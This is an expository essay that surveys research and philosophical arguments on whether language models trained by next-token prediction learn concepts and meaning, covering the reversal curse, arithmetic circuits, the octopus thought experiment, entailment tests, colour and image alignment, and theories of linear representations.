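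Someone who has the concept of a mother and learns that Mary is Tom's mother can also say that Tom is Mary's child. Language models can do this too if the fact is in the prompt, but they fail when they have to recall it from training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reached the same conclusion in a controlled experiment. It attributed the failure to the order of the training text rather than to an inability to understand inverse relations, and the failure nearly disappeared when the model was trained on both orders.

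The loss partly explains this. Training on the sentence "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that strengthening the connection from A to B in the network's weights need not strengthen the one from B to A. But text that says "A is B" in one place is more likely to say "B is A" in another, so a model that learned both directions at once would predict better. Here too, training doesn't find the more general solution, even though that solution would lower the loss.

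More text does not fully fix the reversal curse, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got much better results by also training on text with the word order reversed but names left intact.

Newer models still show this failure. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports four reversal tests, three of them on Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model from 2025. Models given ordinary next-token training scored near 0% on all four, even though the training data showed many other facts in both directions. Training Gemma to fill in hidden parts of sentences instead raised its score to 45% on a test about invented celebrities, and an older model built for filling gaps reached 86%. When the researchers never hid the first-named person or thing during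 training, scores fell to zero on the tests they repeated.

They also found that, in models that had learned to answer in both directions, the representation of a fact stayed far from that of its reverse. In Gemma, a probe could not distinguish steps between a fact and its reverse from steps between unrelated facts. The models appear to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, although the probe could detect only simple linear relationships. If so, even correct answers in both directions don't establish that a model has one concept of the fact.

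### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Arithmetic was Branwen's best example of when a network would do better to learn a rule than to store answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how the base model Llama3-8B completes prompts like "226 − 68 =", and found that it uses neither a table of stored answers nor the method taught in school.

Most of the model's arithmetic depends on about 200 units in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the units there. One of them responds when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. No single unit works out the answer, but several can identify it together. For example, if one unit raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, another of results from 140 to 165, and a third of results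 ending in 8, then 158 is the only number that all three make more likely.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to simple patterns of this kind. They then switched off all the units for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other problems.

They also followed another model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. The partial rules were already present at the earliest stage where the model did arithmetic well, and it kept adding to them. There was no sign of the switch to a general method that Branwen expected. One reason may be that these models read a number such as 226 as a single token. Column addition needs separate digits, so models that read digit by digit might learn a different method.

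Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a much tidier account of largely the same models. They found that the models represent each number as a position on several dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, plus a position along a line. To add 6 and 8, a model turns the ten-step dial by 6 and then by 8. It ends on 4, the last digit of 14, and the other dials and the line help determine the rest of the answer. When they replaced a number's representation with one built only from these components, the replacement restored the correct answer almost as well as the original did.

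The two accounts may be compatible. A unit that activates for results ending in 8 could be responding to the ten-step dial, and Kantamneni and Tegmark described individual units in terms of the dials. Whether the model has one method or many shortcuts would then depend partly on whether you describe its representations or its units.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether the partial rules depend on wording. In three Llama-3 base models, it found a core of units that contributes to the answer whether a problem appears in symbols, in Python code or as a story. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying the core units' values from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This is partly unsurprising, since the copied values may simply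 have carried over the answer that the successful attempt had already produced. But because the copying worked across formats, the units must represent the answer in much the same way in each.

These partial rules therefore affect the output and are fairly stable across wordings, two properties that people in this debate usually attribute only to concepts. They are less reliable than a real method of addition, and Llama3-8B still gets some of these problems wrong.

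### Predicting meanings instead of words

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks predicting words is the wrong task. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate, so a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each token has an 87% chance of going wrong somewhere in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this is a problem with writing long answers one token at a time. The model may still have learned to predict well, and a program that checks the model's output and backtracks could correct the errors.

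LeCun's alternative is JEPA, an architecture that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out unimportant details. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a version of JEPA has let a robot move objects it had never seen. LeCun has since launched a startup, AMI Labs, to develop the approach. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reported that LeCun thinks current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

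The robot is evidence that predicting abstract states works, which doesn't count against predicting words. LeCun defines intelligence in terms of solving unfamiliar problems, which a model could do badly even if it had many concepts. Transformer's article leaves open the possibility that LeCun's approach will work. But it also says that language models have had to build complex representations to predict as well as they do, and that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working.

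Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, tried a more modest change. They argue that ordinary training emphasises surface patterns because it accepts only the word that the writer used. In "this sticker can be placed here", a model gets no credit for expecting "attached" or "put". Their loss adds up the probabilities of all the suitable synonyms:

concept loss = −log₂ (sum of the probabilities of the words in the set)

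If a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2, "attached" 0.25 and "put" 0.15, its ordinary loss is 2.3 bits and its concept loss is 0.7 bits.

They gave nine base models brief extra training with this loss on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Afterwards, the models' representations matched human judgements of sentence similarity more closely and worked better for sorting and grouping short texts. The models also answered more science and factual questions correctly, but they did not improve on common-sense questions and became slightly worse at predicting text overall. Extra training with the ordinary loss, or with random words in place of the synonyms, gave smaller gains, so some of the improvement came from the synonyms.

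That is good evidence that the ordinary loss isn't the best one for organising representations by meaning. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training misses the meanings, since a model still gets the lowest average loss by matching how often writers use each synonym. Zhang and colleagues also took their synonyms from the base models' top 100 predictions. They used either the base model's representations or its post-trained version to choose the suitable ones. At least in the first case, next-token prediction had already taught the model much about which words could replace each other.

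## The case that text alone cannot supply meaning

A model can learn that "put" can replace "placed", which is a fact about two words. A sceptic can accept this and still ask what either word has to do with the act of putting something somewhere. This objection is independent of the one about shortcuts. Even if a model predicted perfectly, by the best possible method, the sceptic would deny that it had learned what words mean.

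### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known version of this objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use those expressions. Intents concern things outside language. For example, someone who says "Could you open the window?" wants fresh air, and a listener who understands the sentence works out that purpose.

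In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict what the second islander will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers the first islander itself. Small talk goes well. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what bears and sticks are, so it can't help.

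Bender and Koller argue that meaning relates form to something that is not form. A text-only learner receives only form, and they hold that nobody can learn a relation from examples of one side of it. IBM's program could work out which French words go with which English ones because it had both texts. The octopus receives only form, so they conclude that a system like it "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

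The objection applies even to models with rich internal representations. Even if researchers found a feature for coconuts in the octopus's brain that passed every probing and intervention test, the octopus still couldn't pick out a coconut on a beach. The feature might be linked to others for palm trees, food and rope, but the octopus couldn't match those to things in the world either.

The story also contains a forecast that the octopus will fail in the emergency. Whether it would fail depends on how much it has read. Two islanders may never have discussed weapons, but a language model has read many accounts of people fending off bears and could describe a spear that works. For Bender and Koller, such advice would have meaning only because the islander can make sense of it. The success of chat assistants therefore counts against the forecast but not against their definition of meaning. Even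 for the forecast, it isn't a clean test, because the assistants have had post-training and many have also learned from images.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference, the connection of words to objects, is the key to meaning. People can imagine, for example, postage stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of pheromones. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so the set of them can't be what the term means to people. These stamps share a role: you pay for one and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. Some words, such as "justice", have no object to point to. And most people who use f = ma can say little about what force or mass physically is, yet the equation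 means something to them.

On this view, text is good evidence about meaning because human concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning concepts from text to working out gravity from the movements of the moon. They also conclude that researchers can tell which meanings a model has only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not by looking at its training data or objective.

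This reply is strong for "justice" but weaker for "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and they concede that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. They openly change the definition of meaning, though they give reasons for preferring theirs. Bender and Koller's definition also rests on intents, not reference alone. Piantadosi and Hill answer that a model's internal state can serve as the intent behind its words, but this works only if that state already has meaning.

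Knowing the role something plays may also not be enough to identify it. In Hinton's two family trees, Colin and Alfonso have the same position, so someone who knew only the family relationships could not tell which man was which. More facts about the two families would distinguish them, but it is an open question whether the relations in human text leave other such ambiguities. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even theories that base meaning on inference need some contact with the world, such as saying "this is a cat" when you see one.

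### Words that refer through their history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that meaning requires reference but deny that a speaker needs any contact with the thing a word refers to. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, saying that he proved arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Gödel proved it. When Luke texts this sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

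The idea comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anybody knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have said the same things about "water" while referring to different liquids. If Putnam is right, a word's role can't fix its reference, which is a problem for theories that rely on roles alone. But the example also undermines the step from "only form" to "no reference", because the words a model reads have histories that may be enough to fix their reference.

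Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to the linguistic community. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can have such an intention. They ask readers to imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and somehow learns to converse. Most people would probably accept that when Izzy uses the name "Peano", it refers to the mathematician.

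Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that Bender and Koller asked a different question, which was whether a model can *learn* the relation between words and meanings. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke has learned almost nothing about him. If the reply works, it does so by making reference easy to get. That does little to support the claim that prediction forces models to learn concepts, since even a model that predicts badly would process words with the same histories.

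*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a third kind of reply, from the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick. She argues that grounding is supposed to give representations a certain structure, and that researchers should look for that structure in models instead of relying on thought experiments.

### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller made the same argument about computer code. A learner that sees only the text of programs, and never sees them run, should be unable to learn what they do. But programmers also write tests, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3". These tests usually pass, so each one is evidence that two expressions have the same value.

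*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what an ideal learner could learn from such assertions. For any two expressions and any context, the learner can find out whether the expressions have the same value there. It succeeds if its representations of expressions can preserve all these equalities.

If every expression has the same value in every context, the learner always succeeds. To represent "2+6", it goes through a fixed list of all possible strings until it finds one equal to "2+6", perhaps "8", and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they are equal, so the learner can get every equality right without knowing what eight is.

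Learning meaning from text alone can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. For example, a program might check whether a number n is less than a secret number M, which may be infinite. The learner can ask, for any n, whether the result equals "True". If it asks about every n up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes, M could still be 1,001 or infinite. The same is true for any larger limit, so no finite number of questions guarantees a representation that is right for every n.

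Merrill and colleagues take this as support for Bender and Koller, though they don't claim to have proved anything about natural language. The support is fairly weak, because the difficulty comes from the evidence being finite rather than from its being text. The proof requires the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find M by halving the range about 20 times. And a person who could run the programs, but only finitely many times, couldn't rule out an infinite M either.

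*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested networks on an artificial logic language whose expressions have fixed values. After training only on expressions, the networks could consistently compare and evaluate them. They had more trouble with natural language, whose expressions do not all have fixed values.

### Two cats and one cat

Ordinary writers rarely assert that two expressions are equal, but they choose what to say next. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", so someone who has just said the first has little reason to add the second. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this observation into a test for entailment that uses only the probabilities of texts.

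They assume cooperative speakers, who say what they believe, try to be informative and keep it short. Write x for the first sentence, y for the second and "end" for the end of the text:

score = log₂ [p(x, y) / p(x, end)] − log₂ [p(y, y) / p(y, end)]

The first ratio measures how likely a speaker who has said x is to add y rather than stop. The second measures how likely a speaker who has said y is to repeat it rather than stop. If x entails y, adding y after x is exactly as pointless as repeating y, so the ratios are equal and the score is zero.

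Suppose that speakers who have said "I have a cat" repeat it once for every 1,000 times they stop, and that speakers who have said "I have two cats" add "I have a cat" at the same rate. The score is log₂ 1, or zero, which correctly indicates entailment. Now let y be "I have a dog". Speakers also repeat this once per 1,000 stops, but they add it after "I have two cats" once per 20 stops, because it gives new information. The score is log₂ 50, or about 5.6, which indicates no entailment.

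For such speakers, Merrill and colleagues proved that a perfect predictor's probabilities contain the information about which sentences entail which. They later noted an exception, since a sentence that almost contradicts the first can also score zero on their test, as an entailed sentence does. Extracting this information by counting how often sentences occur is impractical for all but the shortest sentences. They estimated that four-word sentences would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and ten-word sentences about ten million times more. They also doubted that neural models would do much better. The test depends on the probability that a speaker says the same thing twice, which cooperative speakers almost never do, so a model can estimate that probability badly with hardly any effect on its average loss.

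Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using four large collections of sentence pairs written by crowd workers. The score distinguished entailment from its absence better than chance, though imperfectly. Contrary to the prediction, however, the models gave entailed sentences higher scores than others, as if people liked to add what their readers already knew. This reversal was stronger in models with lower loss, and in one model it grew sharply after about a billion tokens of training. Pairs about numbers, like the one about cats, mostly followed the original prediction, as did pairs in which entailment depended on "and" or "or".

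People are more redundant than the theory predicts. In six collections of text, Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, while speakers who avoid redundancy should produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. Some writers repeat a point for emphasis, and others sum up what they have said. One reviewer described watery oysters at length and then added, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." The researchers suspect that such summaries caused the reversal, but they call their account preliminary and can't rule out errors in the models' probabilities.

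A theory earns less credit if it gets the direction wrong. The signal may also be reversed because the model favours sentences on the same subject as the previous one, which would tend to raise the scores of entailed sentences. The researchers compared the test with a baseline that used only sentence length, which would not detect a preference for the same subject.

The 2022 proof is the more damaging result for Bender and Koller. Their argument depends on text being one side of a relation and carrying no trace of the other. But people choose sentences for what they mean, and their choices leave traces in the probabilities of those sentences. An ideal model could use these traces to recover a relation between sentences. It could infer that anyone with two cats has a cat, but still be unable to identify a cat in the world. Piantadosi and Hill would count such relations as a large part of the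 meaning of "cat", whereas Bender and Koller would say the essential part was missing.

### Colours without sight

Colour is a good test of how much of the perceived world can be recovered from text, because scientists have measured how similar colours look to people. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, placed 18 common colour words in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. They based the placement on the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples. They then tested whether words that are close together in CIELAB are also close together in the representations of text-only models such as BERT.

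Language models' representations of colour words reflect the similarities between the colours themselves to a modest degree. With colour words in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities reached 0.24 for BERT, where 1 would be a perfect match. Counts of neighbouring words reached 0.17, and a set of fixed word vectors reached 0.23. Methods that nobody credits with concepts can therefore recover much of this structure. Larger versions of BERT matched better than smaller ones, and colour words that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" matched worse. The language models tested learned by filling in or checking words within a text rather than predicting the next one, so the result is mainly evidence about what text contains.

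A matching pattern of similarities doesn't determine which colour "red" refers to. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few examples linking words to real colours to match the remaining words. If so, text had supplied most of the structure, and only the links to colours were missing.

### Captions and pictures

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed something much broader, that as networks improve, their representations converge on the same model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. To test this, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged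 to the same ten pictures. The overlap was larger for better language models.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more pictures. With the original 1,024, one vision model and one language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance. With 15 million, they shared 0.8%. Pairs of vision models, or pairs of language models, still agreed on 35% to 62% in the larger collections. With few pictures, both kinds of model match a car with another car because there is no closer match. With millions, a vision model may match it with a car in the same pose, while a language model may match its caption with one about the same make.

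The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. In a separate test, longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement stopped rising among recent language models when they ranked the models by scores on reasoning tests, and this held for base models too. The upward trend partly continued when they ranked the models by how well they predict text.

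Other work narrows the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size alone can raise its similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the overall similarity disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that shared neighbours are among the weakest kinds of agreement, while the original hypothesis predicts the strongest.

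In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of captions matters. With careful descriptions of photographs, the newer language models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test again matched a vision model more closely (a correlation of 0.66). Shortening the descriptions to a tenth of their length barely weakened the trend. The best pairings of a language model with a vision model shared a little over 30% of their neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind.

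This is good evidence that text carries a coarse outline of the visible world and that language models pick it up. It doesn't show that they have the links Bender and Koller require, because in all these tests the researchers supplied the pairing of captions with pictures. If the two structures matched closely enough, the pairing would be unnecessary, because only one way of lining them up would fit. Some researchers have matched images to words this way, but Koepke and colleagues say the method has worked only on small sets of categories and doesn't scale to realistic data.

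### What evidence could settle

One kind of experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could take a base model trained only on text, attach a camera, and count how many labelled pictures it needs before it can identify coconuts, elms and stamps. They could then compare that count with the number needed by a network with the same camera but no training on text. If the first needed one picture per category and the second needed thousands, text would have supplied nearly everything except the final link between words and things. If both needed thousands, Bender and Koller's forecast about the octopus would look much more plausible.

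Neither result would show whether the last link gives the rest its meaning. Even if they all accepted every measurement, Piantadosi and Hill could say that the model had most of the meaning of "coconut" before it saw the picture, and Bender and Koller could say that it had none. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that agreement between models does not by itself determine what their representations are about.

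That part of the dispute is about the word "meaning", but arguments can still bear on it. Abdou and colleagues mention research showing that people blind from birth know a great deal about which colours are similar. Few would say that "red" means nothing when a blind person uses it. A sceptic who says it means nothing when a text-only model uses it has to explain the difference, probably by pointing to the blind person's other senses and dealings with people who see. The sceptic can give that answer, but only by conceding that a word can have meaning for somebody who has never perceived what it names.

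## Whether lowering prediction error requires concepts or only allows them

People can agree that text carries a great deal of information about the world even if they disagree about whether it can supply meaning. But a model might predict text well without organising that information into concepts. Hinton, Sutskever and Branwen need the stronger claim that a network of feasible size can predict well *only* by representing the facts behind the words. Probability theory settles part of this claim, and the rest depends on network design and the effects of training.

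### Two topics and an ambiguous word

Let c be a latent variable, such as the topic of a text. The best possible prediction of the next word is a weighted average over the values of c:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | c, context) · p(c | context)

The formula multiplies the probability of the next word given each topic by the probability that the text is on that topic, then adds up the results. It holds for any latent variable because it follows from the basic rules of probability.

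Suppose half the texts containing the words "The bank was" are about money and half are about rivers, and fishing rods are nine times as common in the river texts. After a sentence about a fishing rod, the text is about a river with probability 0.9. If "muddy" is the next word with probability 0.45 in river texts and 0.01 in money texts, the best probability to give it is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.406.

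| Next word | Money texts | River texts | No clue | After a fishing rod | After a cheque book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.095 | 0.455 |
| muddy | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.230 | 0.406 | 0.054 |
| anything else | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.499 | 0.491 |

A model that ignores the topic has to use the "no clue" column everywhere, which adds about 0.2 bits to its prediction error on this word after either clue. To avoid that extra error, a model must change its predictions with the clues exactly as it would if it had inferred the topic.

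This includes the way clues combine. Suppose the text also mentions a heron, which is another nine-to-one sign of a river. The odds that the text is about a river are now 81 to 1, but the probability of "muddy" rises only from 0.41 to 0.44, because it can't exceed 0.45, its probability when the text is certainly about a river. A simple shortcut would multiply each word's probability by a fixed factor for each clue, then rescale the results to add up to one. If the factors are correct for a single clue, the shortcut gives "muddy" a probability of 0.57 after two.

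A perfect predictor must behave as if it had inferred the topic, but it need not store the topic as a separate quantity. An enormous table of contexts and their predictions would work equally well. As Kong and colleagues acknowledged, a network could also connect each clue directly to each word it affects. It could then add corrections for combinations of clues. Connecting 1,000 clues to 1,000 words this way takes a million connections, while routing them all through one number for the topic takes 2,000. Storing the topic therefore helps a small network, but a large one has room for the million direct connections.

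These predictions also don't determine which latent variable to store. If we replace the river topic with one in which "closed" never appears and "muddy" has a probability of 0.499, and give the fishing-rod text a 19% chance of being about money instead of 10%, the predictions stay the same. A topic affects many other words too, and these would narrow the choice, but not necessarily to only the topics a person would name.

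Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, works out more generally what low loss requires of a network's last representation. A language model's final step, the output layer, holds a vector for each token. It scores a token by multiplying that vector with the representation, number by number, and adding up the results. If two contexts call for different predictions but have the same representation, any output layer will give them the same prediction, and the loss will stay above its minimum. The representation can leave out anything that doesn't change the next token's probabilities.

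Networks can also make the same predictions while storing information in different formats. For example, one network might track the topic with one number and the tense with another. A second network could store the sum and difference of those numbers and, with a suitably adjusted output layer, make identical predictions. Neither of its numbers would track the topic alone, but a probe could still recover the topic by adding them.

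Low loss therefore requires information about the topic to reach the last representation wherever it affects the next token. This does not require an internal feature that is stable across wordings. Even a giant table meets the requirement, because its predictions also contain that information. Three groups of theorists have tried to show that prediction leads to more structure than this.

### Log-probabilities of concepts

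Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts produces both the context and the next token. They also assume that the context is informative about the next token only through those concepts, so p(next | c, context) in the formula becomes simply p(next | c). Under some further conditions, they prove that

representation ≈ A · [log p(c₁ | context), log p(c₂ | context), …] + b

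The list in brackets has one entry for each possible combination of concept values. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context. With two topics, the list for the fishing-rod text contains log₂ 0.1 and log₂ 0.9, or −3.32 and −0.15, and each number in the representation is a weighted sum of these two plus a constant. Changing one yes-or-no concept while keeping the others fixed would always move the representation along the same line, which would explain why simple probes work so well.

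The proof requires that the model has learned the true distribution, that its output vectors point in enough different directions, and that there is a set of tokens that differ very little in what they reveal about the concepts. Its most demanding condition is that the context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts. The bank example fails this condition, because if the fishing-rod text continues with "closed", the chance that it is about money is 0.05/0.095, or 53%.

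Even where the theorem holds, A may mix the concepts together, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that each concept gets its own number in the representation. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while a representation usually has a few thousand numbers, so A has to compress a long list into a much shorter one.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on the Llama 2 and Pythia models, using word pairs that differ in one of 27 yes-or-no concepts. For each concept, they computed the difference between the representations of the two words in a pair and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The difference aligned with the classifier for the same concept much more than with the other 26. This result agrees with the theorem, but the test is weak because they trained each classifier on the same pairs they compared it with.

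The theorem also assumes that concepts generate the text. It describes how a perfect predictor would represent those concepts, so it cannot show that generating the text required them.

### Concepts in a table of possible next words

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) start instead from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries, so if k of the V words in the vocabulary follow a context, each of those words gets 1 − k/V and every other word gets −k/V.

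Suppose the vocabulary has four words and the text consists of sentences like "The organism that has eyes is the trout." Two words can follow each context, so every entry is either 0.5 or −0.5:

| Next word | has eyes | has a brain | feeds on sunlight | lives in the pond | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| trout | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
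| rose | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| waterlily | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites such a table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has one number per word (the last two columns), one number per context, and an overall strength called its singular value. Here two patterns reproduce the whole table:

| | Strength | has eyes | has a brain | feeds on sunlight | lives in the pond |
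|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Pattern 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying strength, word number and context number for each pattern and adding the results recovers the entry for "dog" after "has eyes": 1.73 × 0.5 × 0.58 + 1 × (−0.5) × 0 = 0.5. Pattern 1 separates animals from plants, and pattern 2 separates what lives in the pond from what doesn't. The data has no labels for either distinction.

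Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that a network trained for long enough ends up with word and context vectors that follow these patterns, although it never builds the table. They also show that it learns strong patterns first. In a simplified version of training that uses squared error, the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength. The network in this example would learn to separate animals from plants in 58% of the time it needs to learn the pond pattern.

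Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that single patterns in real text, taken from children's stories and Wikipedia articles, usually had no meaning that a person could recognize. Combinations of the five to seven strongest patterns were easier to interpret. Words whose plus and minus signs matched across all of these patterns formed groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months.

Researchers had been extracting meaning from tables of word counts in much this way since the 1990s. The new result is that next-token training implicitly performs a similar calculation. But Zhao and Thrampoulidis's proof treats the vector for each context as a list of numbers that training can set freely, whereas a real network has to compute that vector from the words in the context. They also assume that each vector has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, while vectors in real models have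 far fewer. Their proof that the table predicts the vectors is complete only for symmetric cases, and they support the rest with experiments.

### Why the same concept keeps the same direction

In many models, the step from the vector for "queen" to the vector for "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why prediction might produce such parallel directions. The paper assumes that yes-or-no concepts determine the next token. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" implies that the person is royal but not whether they are male or female.

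One reason comes from how a model computes probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen" equals the context's representation multiplied by the difference between the two words' output vectors. Suppose male words are twice as likely as their female counterparts in every context that leaves sex open. Multiplying the representation of any such context by either the king–queen difference or the man–woman difference must then give log 2. The two differences must therefore be identical, apart from any part that doesn't change these products. But a constant ratio is unrealistic, since male words are more likely in a sentence about a navy in 1800 and female words are more likely in one about a convent.

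The other reason is a bias in gradient descent. Some contexts rule out one value of a concept. For example, after "The queen's only brother is a", the probability of any female word should be zero. A model's probabilities can get close to zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the male and female output vectors apart. Gradient descent tends to push them in the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin, which is the same for every male–female pair. Jiang and colleagues prove this only for a simplified part of the training problem that involves a single concept.

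In simulations with three to seven concepts, the directions were nearly parallel, with average cosine similarities from 0.97 to almost 1, where 1 means exactly parallel. The match was much looser in Llama 2. The difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passage still aligned more closely with the difference between French and Spanish words than with most other concepts.

Their model also requires each token to reveal the value of every concept. "King" reveals both sex and rank, but "muddy" does not reveal whether a text is about money or rivers. Still, the argument from gradient descent gives a reason to expect that training tends to produce one arrangement out of the many that predict about equally well.

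### When no context repeats

The table of possible next words works because several words follow the same context. "Trout" follows both "has eyes" and "lives in the pond", and each of these contexts also allows another word. These overlaps link the words. But a context of a few hundred tokens almost never occurs twice, so the training data pairs it with exactly one next token, which researchers call one-hot data.

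Suppose each of the four contexts in the example had occurred once, each with a different next word. The centred table would then have three patterns of equal strength, and "dog" would be as far from "trout" as from "rose". Zhao and Thrampoulidis acknowledge that the patterns are trivial in this balanced case. The theory predicts that after long enough training, contexts with the same next token have identical representations and those with different next tokens are equally far apart, but real language models group contexts by meaning.

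*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) investigated this puzzle with artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 examples consists of a unique identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The correct next token is one of eight labels that name the colour and shape, so "768, dark red, small circle" is followed by the single token RED_CIRCLE. The label is an arbitrary symbol to the network, and nothing in it shows that RED_CIRCLE and RED_SQUARE share a colour. The network could memorise the label for each identification number without using the colours or shapes.

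The researchers trained transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) of several sizes and compared how they represented every pair of examples. After 30 passes through the data, the largest network grouped examples by shared attributes, so that red circles lay closer to red squares than to blue stars. In some networks this grouping accounted for nearly all the structure in the representations. After 10,000 passes the grouping had weakened, and the representations had moved towards eight equally separated clusters, one for each label. The grouping was clearest in the largest networks, and it also faded most in them.

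Two other languages gave broadly similar results. In one, the classes of a subject and a verb together determined which objects could follow. In the other, a word's place in a nested structure determined whether it mattered. The grouping appeared later in this second language, and narrow networks kept more of it to the end.

The researchers reproduced the effect in a much simpler model that adds up the vectors of the words in the context and scales the result to a fixed length. This model has no attention or stacked layers, so the grouping doesn't require them. Contexts describing a red circle and a red square can both contain the token "dark red", so adjusting that token's vector changes both representations. The theory that posed the puzzle left out these shared words by giving each context its own vector. Zhao and colleagues prove that the first step of training, from a suitable starting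 point, pushes representations towards grouping by attributes, but that the arrangement with the lowest loss groups them only by label.

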